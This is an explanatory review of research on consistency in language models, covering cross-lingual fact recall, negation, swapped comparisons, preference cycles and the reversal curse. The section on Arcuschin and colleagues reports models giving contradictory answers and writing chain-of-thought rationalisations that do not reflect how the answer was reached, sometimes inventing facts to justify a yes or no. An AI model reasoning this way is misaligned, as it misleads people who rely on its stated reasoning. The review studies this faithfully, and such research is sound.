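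A classifier of this kind learns from labelled examples, so it shows only that the information can be extracted. Ahmad and colleagues have better evidence from Llama-3B's own verdicts, whose score rose to 0.841 when they shifted and rotated the model's Arabic activations to line up with the English ones. They did this at no more than three layers and without changing the model's weights. Across all eight models and all the languages, they attribute slightly more than half of the gap to models encoding information less well outside English, and the rest to models not using what they encode.

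These models have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and results for more capable models are mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) compared accuracy on commonsense questions in English and Chinese. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking did 8.3 percentage points worse in Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.6 did 6.0 points better. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model got the same questions right in both languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared the answers themselves. It sampled four open models repeatedly to allow for random variation and found their factual behaviour "systematically unstable" across languages.

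Consistency across languages seems to depend a lot on whether the model must recall an obscure fact. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They consider transfer between languages nearly solved on one set of mathematics problems and one of multiple-choice questions, but do not say this of ECLeKTic, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. When OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B answered one of these questions correctly in the article's language, it also answered correctly in other languages 53.5% of the time. The figure for the larger GPT-OSS 120B was 61%.

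Those percentages exaggerate the language barrier. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time in both the original language and translation does equally well in both, but after a success in the original language it will still fail in translation 70% of the time. Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a line relating the two success rates. Its slope was about 0.82 for both GPT-OSS models, so if a model always recalls a fact in the original language, it recalls it about 82% of the time in another. The larger model recalled more facts, but it was no better at transferring them between languages.

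Whether a model answers a question correctly in another language may depend more on the script than on the language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analysed five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and a similar set of questions. They controlled for the model, question difficulty and the model's reading ability in each language. The models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the fact's original language, and sharing the language had no significant additional effect.

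One possible reason is that the model fails to recognise a name written in another script. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely recalled a fact consistently when they failed to match the people or things involved across languages. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original script. Compared with the same opening without the name, this raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 26.1% to 28.6% when the scripts differed, but left it at 32.7% when they matched. Supplying the name closed a little over a third of the gap. The rest must have other causes, which may include ambiguous translations of rare names.

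In all these studies, a fact might have appeared in several languages in the training data, which would make transfer look better than it is. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) ruled this out by training a model with no Persian text about the people or things in question. Of the facts it learned in English, the model could also give 39.9% in Persian, compared with a floor of 26.0% for a model with no transfer.

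## What happens when "not" is added to a question?

Adding "not" to a question should change the answer, but early language models often gave the same one. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted a negation into 42,867 fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared each model's answers with and without it. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and was slightly more confident after "cannot". It did better on Lexus, answering that Toyota owns the company and Ferrari does not. In the largest group of facts, BERT-large's first choice stayed the same in 45% of pairs, compared with 79% and 89% for two versions of ELMo, an older model.

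Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation poorly because negative sentences are too rare in training text. But when they trained a BERT model from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negative, it memorised most of the training sentences and still completed only about 20% of new ones correctly, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, the model judged every new sentence correctly, which shows that it could learn negation when taught directly.

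Among models of the GPT-3 generation, larger ones were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, according to work cited in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Only training models to follow instructions made them more sensitive.

### Recent models still repeat themselves

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight newer models on pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", asking each question separately. A model that answers "Madrid" to both has said that Madrid is the capital and that it isn't. Any other city would correctly answer the second question.

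The questions come from six existing benchmarks. Questions from PopQA and RippleEdits require the model to recall facts, those from PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds come with documents about invented people and places, and those from GQA and PTR come with pictures. The researchers negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They built 126,756 pairs and kept the 105,048 that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged to be grammatical, unambiguous and faithful to the original question. Most of the rejected pairs used "never", which can add a meaning about time.

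The main results come from a held-out half of the pairs and include only questions that the model answered correctly without the negation. The answer should change when "not" is added, and the table shows the percentage of these cases in which it did.

| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 68.2 | 44.8 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
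| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 34.9 | 73.7 | 68.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 55.2 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 61.4 | 57.1 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 58.3 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 56.2 | 32.0 | 65.3 | 30.5 | – | – | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 40.8 | 14.1 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 46.3 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.3 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 32.2 | – | – | 28.9 |

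The models therefore repeated their original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

The failure occurs whether the model has to recall the fact or can find it in the text or picture provided, so lack of access to the fact isn't the main problem. The low SynthWorlds scores deserve less weight than the others because that benchmark contributes only 840 of the 105,048 pairs. In the average, it counts as much as PopQA, which contributes 37,426.

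A model can change its answer and still be wrong. If a footballer later became a coach, a model could answer "footballer" to the plain question and "coach" to the negated one. Yoon and colleagues would count this as a change, even though the second answer is wrong because he was also a coach. They restricted PhantomWiki to questions with a single answer but describe no such rule for the other benchmarks, so the models may do somewhat worse than the table suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the models' answers had changed, including its own. In a human check of Gemma 3-12B's answers, Luna's judgments matched the majority of three annotators 98% of the time.

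### Confidence and favourite answers

On average across the six open models, the more probable the original answer was, the more often the model repeated it after "not" was added to the question. For example, the surer a model was that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more likely it would tend to be to answer "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital.

For example, suppose a model gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 6 on the plain question, and adding "not" lowers the first by 2 and raises the second by 1. "Madrid" still wins, by 8 to 7. If "Madrid" had started at 8, "Paris" would have won by 7 to 6. An adjustment that does not grow with the original lead will therefore fail on the answers with the largest leads.

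Models also favour certain answers to negated questions. A model that answers "Paris" whenever someone asks what is not a country's capital will be right about every country except France. Yoon and colleagues found that in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, adding "not" changed the answer less often when the model's answer to the original question was also the one it favoured for negated questions.

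Their measure probably exaggerates this effect. They identify the favourite as the most frequent answer to negated questions and do not say that they leave out repeated answers. If they include them, an answer that the model repeats unusually often is more likely to be counted as the favourite. The models' internal workings provide better evidence of the habit.

### From "not" to "Paris"

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *neurons* then adjust the result. The model computes its answer at the last token of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues studied this process in four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, using cases in which the answer had changed successfully. Their main method was *activation patching*, which means copying an internal value from the model's run on one question into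 its run on the other and measuring how much the answer changes. A patch scores 0% if it has no effect and 100% if it moves the preference between "Madrid" and "Paris" all the way from its value in one run to its value in the other.

For "What is not the capital of Spain?", they propose roughly the following sequence:

1. In layers 8 to 11, attention heads carry information about "not" to the words that set the type of answer, "the capital of". Patching this route moved the preference by 15.1%.
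2. In layers 22 to 25, heads carry the information from those words to the last token, where patching moved the preference by 21.9%. The direct route from "not" to the last token hardly mattered, at 1.3%.
3. The model's internal state at the last token shifts in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The researchers call this direction the *negation signal*.
4. In later layers, heads that use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to it. Other heads keep supporting city names in general, while some neurons favour a particular city, such as "Paris".

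The neurons in the last step tend to promote the same few answers within a category, whatever the original answer was. This would explain why a model often gives these answers, and why it does not reliably avoid one when the question rules it out.

The order of the steps is partly inferred, since each patch was a separate experiment. Other interventions show that the parts matter. Subtracting the negation signal restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3-12B. Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values on the question without "not" restored it in 56.3% of cases. That reset moved the preference by 35.2%, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen parts. Most of the preference shift therefore depends on something else.

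The signal is also much harder to find in other models. Removing the signal at a layer fixed in advance raised the rate of original answers by 37 percentage points in Gemma 3-12B, about 10 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.1 in Llama 3.1-8B. Although the chosen layer was not the best one for Llama, these results are too weak to support a general account of how language models process "not".

### Why the correction falls short

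When Gemma 3-12B wrongly repeats an answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. When the model changed its answer successfully, the share of attention that one head in layer 31 placed on words like "Spain" dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it failed, the share started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% after "not" was added.

Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the changes in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer. When they removed what five heads contributed from words like "Spain", the model still repeated 94.9% of its answers. Doubling the change in 256 neurons reduced repetition to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. Separate tests on successful cases suggest that the doubling works mainly by making "Madrid" less likely, since it made the alternative slightly less likely too.

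These results show that a stronger correction can fix some failures, but not that confident answers fail because the model retrieves them more strongly. The researchers looked for stronger retrieval in failed cases and did not find it in any of the four models.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, give a different explanation. They asked six open models to complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in 92 to 97% of the plain sentences but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, adding "not" shifted the scores toward the right answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog" in the attention heads of later layers. Blocking attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated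 sentences to between 64 and 69%, although the researchers chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results.

In both accounts, the model registers "not", but something outweighs its effect. The accounts differ on whether a separate shortcut overrides the correction or the correction is too weak to begin with. Both could be true, especially since one task requires finding an animal outside a whole class and the other requires avoiding one particular city.

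### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak for confident answers, training could make it grow with confidence. Yoon and colleagues designed a method to do this, called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores and stretches it by a factor β:

target scores = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

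The researchers choose the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, that puts some alternative ahead of the original answer by as much as the original answer led on the plain question. In the earlier example, "Madrid" led "Paris" by 10 to 6, and "not" changed the scores to 8 and 7. "Paris" must therefore lead by 4, which takes a β of about 2.7. If "Madrid" had started at 12 and "not" had shifted both scores by the same amounts, "Paris" would have to lead by 6, and β would be 4. They then train the model to match the target scores for the first token of its answer, and penalize it for changing its answers to plain questions.

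Training Gemma 3-12B only on PopQA questions raised the share of answers that changed under negation from 58.1% to 96.6% on new PopQA questions. The share also rose from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five benchmarks, so the model had not just learned a rule for PopQA. Accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, and the average score on four general tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Standard training methods changed at least as many answers, but with side effects. Two methods that penalise the original answer often produced replacements of the wrong kind. Fine-tuning on chosen substitutes produced the right kind of answer, but on PopQA the model then gave the same reply to about 92% of the negated questions in each category. Repeating one reply is consistent as long as the model gives a different one when that reply is wrong. The model did this less often after fine-tuning, and when the original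 answer was already its most common reply, the share of answers that changed fell from 34.2% to 18.8%.

Yoon and colleagues say that ALiT avoids this problem, but their figures are inconsistent. They report that after ALiT the answer changed in 40.2% of cases when the original answer was the favourite and in 67.1% when it wasn't. No mixture of those two groups can average 85.0% or 96.6%, so the breakdown must cover different questions or contain an error. They also don't report whether the trained model handles double negation, where changing the original answer would be a mistake.

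### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

Hardly anyone would ask what isn't the capital of Spain. *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences*, a study of how people read negation, describes the psychologist Peter Wason's idea that negation comes naturally in a "context of plausible denial", where someone may have believed the thing being denied. "Madrid is not the capital of Portugal" corrects a possible mistake, but the question about Spain has thousands of equally good answers and no obvious purpose. Yoon and colleagues had the questions checked for grammar and told the judge to ignore naturalness.

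A model might therefore treat "not" as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. In that case, "Madrid" would not contradict the first answer. This would also explain the link between confidence and these answers, since a model that is sure of the original answer has more reason to think the user mistyped. The explanation is less convincing for "What is by no means the capital of India?", which nobody would type by accident. The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many people would also answer "Madrid".

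Models also have trouble with negation in more ordinary prompts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". It also cites an audit of ethical decisions in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. People give instructions containing "not" every day, and a model that overlooks the word could do harm.

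### How people process "not"

Yoon and colleagues contrast their mechanism with human negation. They write that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude, whereas models only suppress the original answer. The evidence on how people process negation does not fit this description as neatly.

Much of the evidence on how people process "not" comes from the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word, which is larger when the word is unexpected. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) reviews the main experiments. In a 1983 study by Fischler and colleagues, the true sentence "A rose is not an insect" produced a larger response than the false "A rose is not a flower". At that moment, people's brains responded to the association between the words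 and apparently ignored "not", much as BERT did with birds and flying. Nieuwland and Kuperberg found in 2008 that this changes when there is a reason to use the negation. With sentences such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous", the response was larger when the sentence was false, so people had taken account of "not" straight away.

Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tracked the mouse movements of 78 people as they placed phrases like "not good" on a scale from bad to good. The cursor first moved towards "good" and then turned towards "bad", but on average stopped short of where people put "bad". This fits the idea that people retrieve the original meaning first. Yet Zuanazzi and colleagues suggest that human negation may be a "suppression mechanism", which is also how Yoon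 and colleagues describe negation in the models. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) point out in *"Not" in the brain and behavior* that the comparison has limits, because "not good" lies somewhere on a scale, whereas negating a whole sentence changes the conditions under which it is true.

None of these experiments asked people to name something that is not the capital of Spain. Someone asked to do this would probably think of Madrid and then pick another city, and a model could do the same in a chain of thought. Yoon and colleagues don't report testing this or say whether Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna could reason before answering. High reasoning effort greatly improved GPT-5.4's handling of nested negation in Gu and Chen's test, so the repetition rates may be much lower for models that reason first.

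## When do models give the same answer to opposite comparisons?

Swapping the names in a comparison reverses its meaning without adding the word "not". If towns X and Y lie at different latitudes, the correct answer is yes to exactly one of "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", so a model that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to study whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produces its answer.

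Their questions cover 29 properties, such as the release dates of films, the lengths of books and the longitudes of US cities. They left out well-known people, places and works to make the questions harder. The final set has 4,834 pairs, each with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. They tested 15 models from six developers, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times, with a different amount of thinking allowed each time. As a baseline, they added a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained only to predict text. In the prompt, they told the model that the question had a clear yes or no answer and asked it to think step by step. Each model answered every question ten times.

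### Which pairs count

The researchers flag a pair as "unfaithful" only if it meets three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. This is the same as giving one answer in at least 15 of the 20 responses. For example, if a model says yes nine times when the answer is yes and six times when it is no, it is 90% accurate on one question, 40% accurate on the other, and has said yes 15 times.
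2. The model leans towards yes or no on that type of question, such as all questions about which of two books is shorter. Half the correct answers are yes, so the researchers look for a departure of at least 5 points from an even split.
3. The question with the lower accuracy is the one where this lean leads to the wrong answer.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that met all three. The last column comes from a repeat in which five of the models could also answer "N/A".

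| Model | Flagged pairs (%) | With "N/A" allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 | 12.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 | 4.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 | – |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B (baseline) | 3.25 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.06 |
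| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04 | – |

These figures count pairs on which a model leans strongly toward one answer, so they are not contradiction rates. A model that answered by tossing a coin would contradict itself on half the pairs, but the criteria would flag almost none of them because it would favor neither answer. A pair is also not flagged if a model says yes ten times to one question and four times to its opposite, for 14 yeses out of 20, even though 40% of the possible combinations of one answer to each question are contradictory. On a flagged pair, at least half of these combinations are contradictory, provided every response is a yes or a no. GPT-4o-mini's contradiction rate must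 therefore be at least about 7%, and it may be much higher.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the rates either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking were about equally accurate, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four times as many flagged pairs.

### The Ajay River

The Ajay River is in India, at about 23 degrees north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24 degrees south. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. It compared the latitudes and concluded that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern.

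The same argument shows that the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 responses. Many of these included the argument that the two places are on different continents, too far apart for "south of" to mean anything, even though the model had compared latitudes across continents when doing so led to "no".

Both answers could be true if "south of" applied only to places in the same region. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore built 2,650 new pairs of places with nearly the same longitude, for questions about north and south, or nearly the same latitude, for questions about east and west. Of these pairs, 9.06% were still flagged for GPT-4o-mini and 4.72% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but none were flagged for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

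Ambiguity is a bigger problem for the low rates than for the high ones. One of the researchers checked a sample of 300 pairs that had passed their filter and judged 2% to be ambiguous, which would be about 97 pairs in the full set. DeepSeek R1 had only 18 flagged pairs, so ambiguous questions could account for all of them, but 97 pairs are too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%. One ambiguous case is a Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradiction about the area of the city of Mérida, which is 27 km² on Spanish Wikipedia and 59 km² on English Wikipedia.

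### A biased answer, or different facts?

Arcuschin and colleagues think that the type of question biases a model towards yes or no, and that the model then writes reasoning to support that answer. They call this *implicit post-hoc rationalization*. They also consider another explanation, that different wordings lead the model to recall different facts, and it then reasons properly from those facts.

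In many cases, the model may have adjusted a fact to justify a "yes", or the question's wording may have changed which fact it recalled. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro said that Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* is longer than Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*, and also said the reverse. It always put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages, but it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten responses to one question and about 600 in all ten responses to the other.

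The rival explanation doesn't account for pairs in which the facts stay the same and only the argument changes. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the median model did this in 18% of them. In another 52%, only the facts changed. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning in these pairs too, because the model gives the right value for one wording and the wrong value for the other. But their first criterion selects pairs in which the model does well on one question and badly on the other, so they would see this pattern whatever the cause. The errors also follow the model's lean, but this isn't evidence of motivated reasoning because the third criterion requires it.

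Recall could even produce the lean towards yes. The question "Was X released later than Y?" may prompt the model to recall a late date for X, whichever film X is, and the model would then tend to answer yes whichever film is named first. This would not explain why models lean towards no on some types of question.

Models sometimes give the same answer to opposite comparisons when they can't recall one of the facts being compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answered in all 25 responses that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave years from 1987 to 2013, and with thinking turned off it answered that it didn't know. It expressed doubt about the dates in about a third of its thinking, but never in the final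 answer.

To test whether the lean exists before the reasoning starts, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal activations, on Llama 3.3 70B's activations as it processed the prompt. On properties not used in training, the best probe explained about 67% of the variation in how often the model said yes to different types of question. This is decent evidence that the lean is there early, though the figure is optimistic because it comes from the best of many layers and positions in the prompt. It does not show that the activations cause the answers, which would require changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies this kind of test to what it calls "pre-committed" answers. It also points out that settling on an answer early isn't always bad, since on an easy question a model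 does better to keep the right answer than to follow a faulty chain of thought.

A tendency to please the user, learned in later training, can't fully explain the lean, since the Llama baseline had more flagged pairs than the related instruction-trained model. The comparison is imperfect, because the baseline's prompt included five worked examples written by the instruction-trained model.

### Sampling, abstention and longer thinking

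Random sampling explains some of the flagged pairs. For eight models with rates below 2%, the researchers collected 100 responses to each question in the flagged pairs, and on average 76% of the pairs still met the criteria. Temperature had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's rate, which stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0.

Letting models answer "N/A" almost eliminated these contradictions in ChatGPT-4o and halved them in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some of those two models' contradictions came from having to choose. It hardly helped GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often.

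Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens also increased the number of flagged pairs, from 2 to 12. With the small limit, the model gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of questions, often because it lacked the information. This fell to 6.5% with the large limit, but the researchers found cases where the model had invented grounds for a yes or a no in its longer reasoning. About 80% of the pairs flagged at the large limit had produced at least one unclear answer at the small one. The 0.04% rate at the small limit is therefore low largely because the model gave no clear answer to questions where it would otherwise have contradicted itself.

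All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates say little about current ones.

### Contradictions that take three answers

A model can pass every test with swapped names and still contradict itself. Suppose it says that Bach was born before Mozart, Mozart before Beethoven, and Beethoven before Bach, and that it reverses each answer when we swap the names. These three statements can't all be true, although any two of them could be. "Born before" is transitive, so the first two answers entail that Bach was born before Beethoven, which contradicts the third. If we draw each answer as an arrow from the earlier composer to the later one, the arrows form a *cycle*.

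Three comparisons with two possible answers each give eight combinations of answers. Six match an order of the composers and two are cycles, so a model that guessed at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. K items have K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 2^(K(K − 1)/2) combinations but only K! orders. With five items, only 120 of the 1,024 combinations (about 12%) are free of cycles.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* turns this into a score for any number of items. The researchers ask about every pair in both orders, draw the arrows, and find how many they must remove to eliminate all cycles:

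inconsistency = arrows to remove / (N(N − 1)/2)

The three composers give six arrows, two for each pair. Removing the two from Beethoven to Bach breaks the cycle, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, because its two answers about each pair would conflict. Random guessing would score at least about 50%, because the two answers would conflict for half the pairs. The score therefore counts both failures of transitivity and the swapped-name failures that Arcuschin and colleagues studied. Finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is impractical for large graphs, so the researchers use an approximation that can overstate the inconsistency.

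In the first test, twelve models had to order 20 artworks by release date and two sets of 20 historical figures by date of birth. DeepSeek R1 scored 1.05% on recent figures and 9.50% on ancient ones, and GPT-4o scored 1.07% and 13.68%. Models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored between 23% and 84% across the three sets.

For points on a plane, the models compared the positions of US cities and states. GPT-4o made no inconsistent judgments about the cities, while Llama 3 8B had an inconsistency rate of 82.2% for east and west but 25.5% for north and south. The researchers attribute the higher east-west rate to negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91 degrees, which many models compared wrongly. A model that always reversed these comparisons would swap east and west consistently and never contradict itself, so the mistakes must have varied from question to question.

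The study also tests models on an invented map and a family tree, with the necessary facts in the prompt. Because the prompt settles every answer, the inconsistency score in these tests is an ordinary error rate. For the family tree, ten statements, such as "C is the father of Z", specified how eleven people in four generations were related. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest error rate, 1.96%, compared with 9.80% for DeepSeek R1 and 13.73% for GPT-4o. Most mistakes involved in-laws or a person's sex. Some were contradictions, such as when DeepSeek R1 called the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

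On the invented map, GPT-4o made no errors when the prompt gave coordinates. When the prompt gave each place's position only relative to the previous one, it scored about 72% for both directions. Guessing would get 50% wrong, so either GPT-4o often reversed directions or the 72% figure measures something other than errors. o4-mini scored 0% and 3.15% on the same task.

### Removing a cycle

The study offers two ways to repair a set of answers. The graph-based method puts the items in order according to how many arrows point at each, then flips the arrows that go against this order. The energy-based method gives every item a position x on a line and adds up a penalty for each answer that i comes before j:

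penalty = max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)

The penalty is zero if j is at least one unit after i. The method then moves the items to minimize the total.

Neither method can identify which of the three answers about the composers is wrong. Each composer has the same number of incoming arrows, so the graph-based method can't rank one order above another. If we count each pair once, placing Bach, Mozart and Beethoven at 0, 1 and 2 gives penalties of 0, 0 and 3. The order Mozart, Beethoven, Bach also gives a total of 3, as does putting all three at the same point, and no arrangement does better. The total penalty therefore doesn't distinguish the one true order from the other consistent orders.

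With more items, the correct answers can override a few wrong ones. When the researchers reversed a small share of the true relations between US states, the energy-based method recovered nearly all of them. But when they repaired Qwen2-7B's answers, the resulting map was close to random. Both methods adjust answers the model has already given, without changing the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on the dates and coordinates themselves. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the positions of the states rose by 69 points to 96%, but its inconsistency in comparing them rose by 0.2 points to 33%. Qwen2-7B became more inconsistent on all five sets.

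### Cycles in preferences

Developers also use models as judges, for example to decide which of two summaries is more coherent. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested ten models on such judgments, on the relevance of documents to a search, and on the order of events in stories. They measured three properties:

- *Transitivity* is the share of randomly chosen sets of items, five in the main results, whose comparisons contain no cycle.
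- *Commutativity* is the share of pairs for which the model prefers the same item when the two trade places in the prompt.
- *Negation invariance* is the share of comparisons in which the model reverses its verdict when the question is negated, for example from "better" to "worse".

A model can do well on one measure of consistency and badly on another. Mistral 7B scored 95.1% for transitivity on the summaries, but 59.9% for commutativity and 51.2% for negation invariance, where guessing would give 50%.

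The high transitivity scores may be misleading. Llama 2 7B scored 88.3% on the summaries, although it changed its preference in 42.5% of pairs when the order was swapped. Five items make ten pairs, so almost no set of five would pass if the measure included both orders, and it must therefore use one verdict per pair. If that verdict comes from a single fixed order, a model that always picks the first item would score 100% for transitivity and 0% for commutativity. The models also had to choose one item from each pair, so equally good summaries could produce a cycle even if the model could detect that they were equal.

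Asking for a chain of thought generally lowered transitivity. On the summaries, it fell from 82.5% to 63.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 93.1% to 79.4% for DeepSeek V2. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may apply different standards to different comparisons when they write out their reasoning, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the river and the salt flat.

They also propose REPAIR, a way to clean up the preferences that developers use to train models. It scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and ranks the items by score. It then replaces the original comparisons with a new set that follows the ranking. In a three-item cycle, each item has one win and one loss, so all three items score zero and REPAIR can't rank them unless other comparisons break the tie.

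To test this, the researchers randomly flipped 10% of a set of human preferences between summaries and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the resulting data. The table gives percentages from 200 test cases.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Flipped data | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| After REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
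| After REPAIR, with negated comparisons | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the gain in transitivity and commutativity came from training on the flipped data, including its contradictions. REPAIR added about three points to each, and some of that may be due to having twice as many comparisons. Negation invariance improved only when the training included negated questions. Agreement with people did not improve after the first step.

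Transitivity matters when software sorts items by asking a model to compare them. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, a sorting program may place A above C without having the model compare them. Liu and colleagues report that more transitive models produce better rankings. They cite Phi-3-mini, which agreed with people on individual pairs less often than GPT-3.5 did, but whose rankings had a correlation of 0.339 with human ones, compared with 0.335 for GPT-3.5. That difference is tiny, and Mistral 7B, the second most transitive of the five models in that test, produced the worst rankings, with a correlation of 0.277.

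## Why does training on "A is B" not teach "B is A"?

Unlike comparisons, many facts stay true when their two parts are swapped. A model fine-tuned on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can often say what Barrington directed, but almost never who directed the film. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse*.

### Experiments with invented facts

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, paired them at random, and divided the pairs into three groups of 30. In the first group, every sentence put the name before the description. In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be stated either way. With 30 paraphrases of each sentence, this made 3,600 short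 documents.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of these and tested it on new wordings of the facts in the first two groups. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The 0.0% is below the 3.3% expected from guessing randomly among the group's 30 names. GPT-3 had probably learned to answer descriptions with names from the second group, where names followed descriptions.

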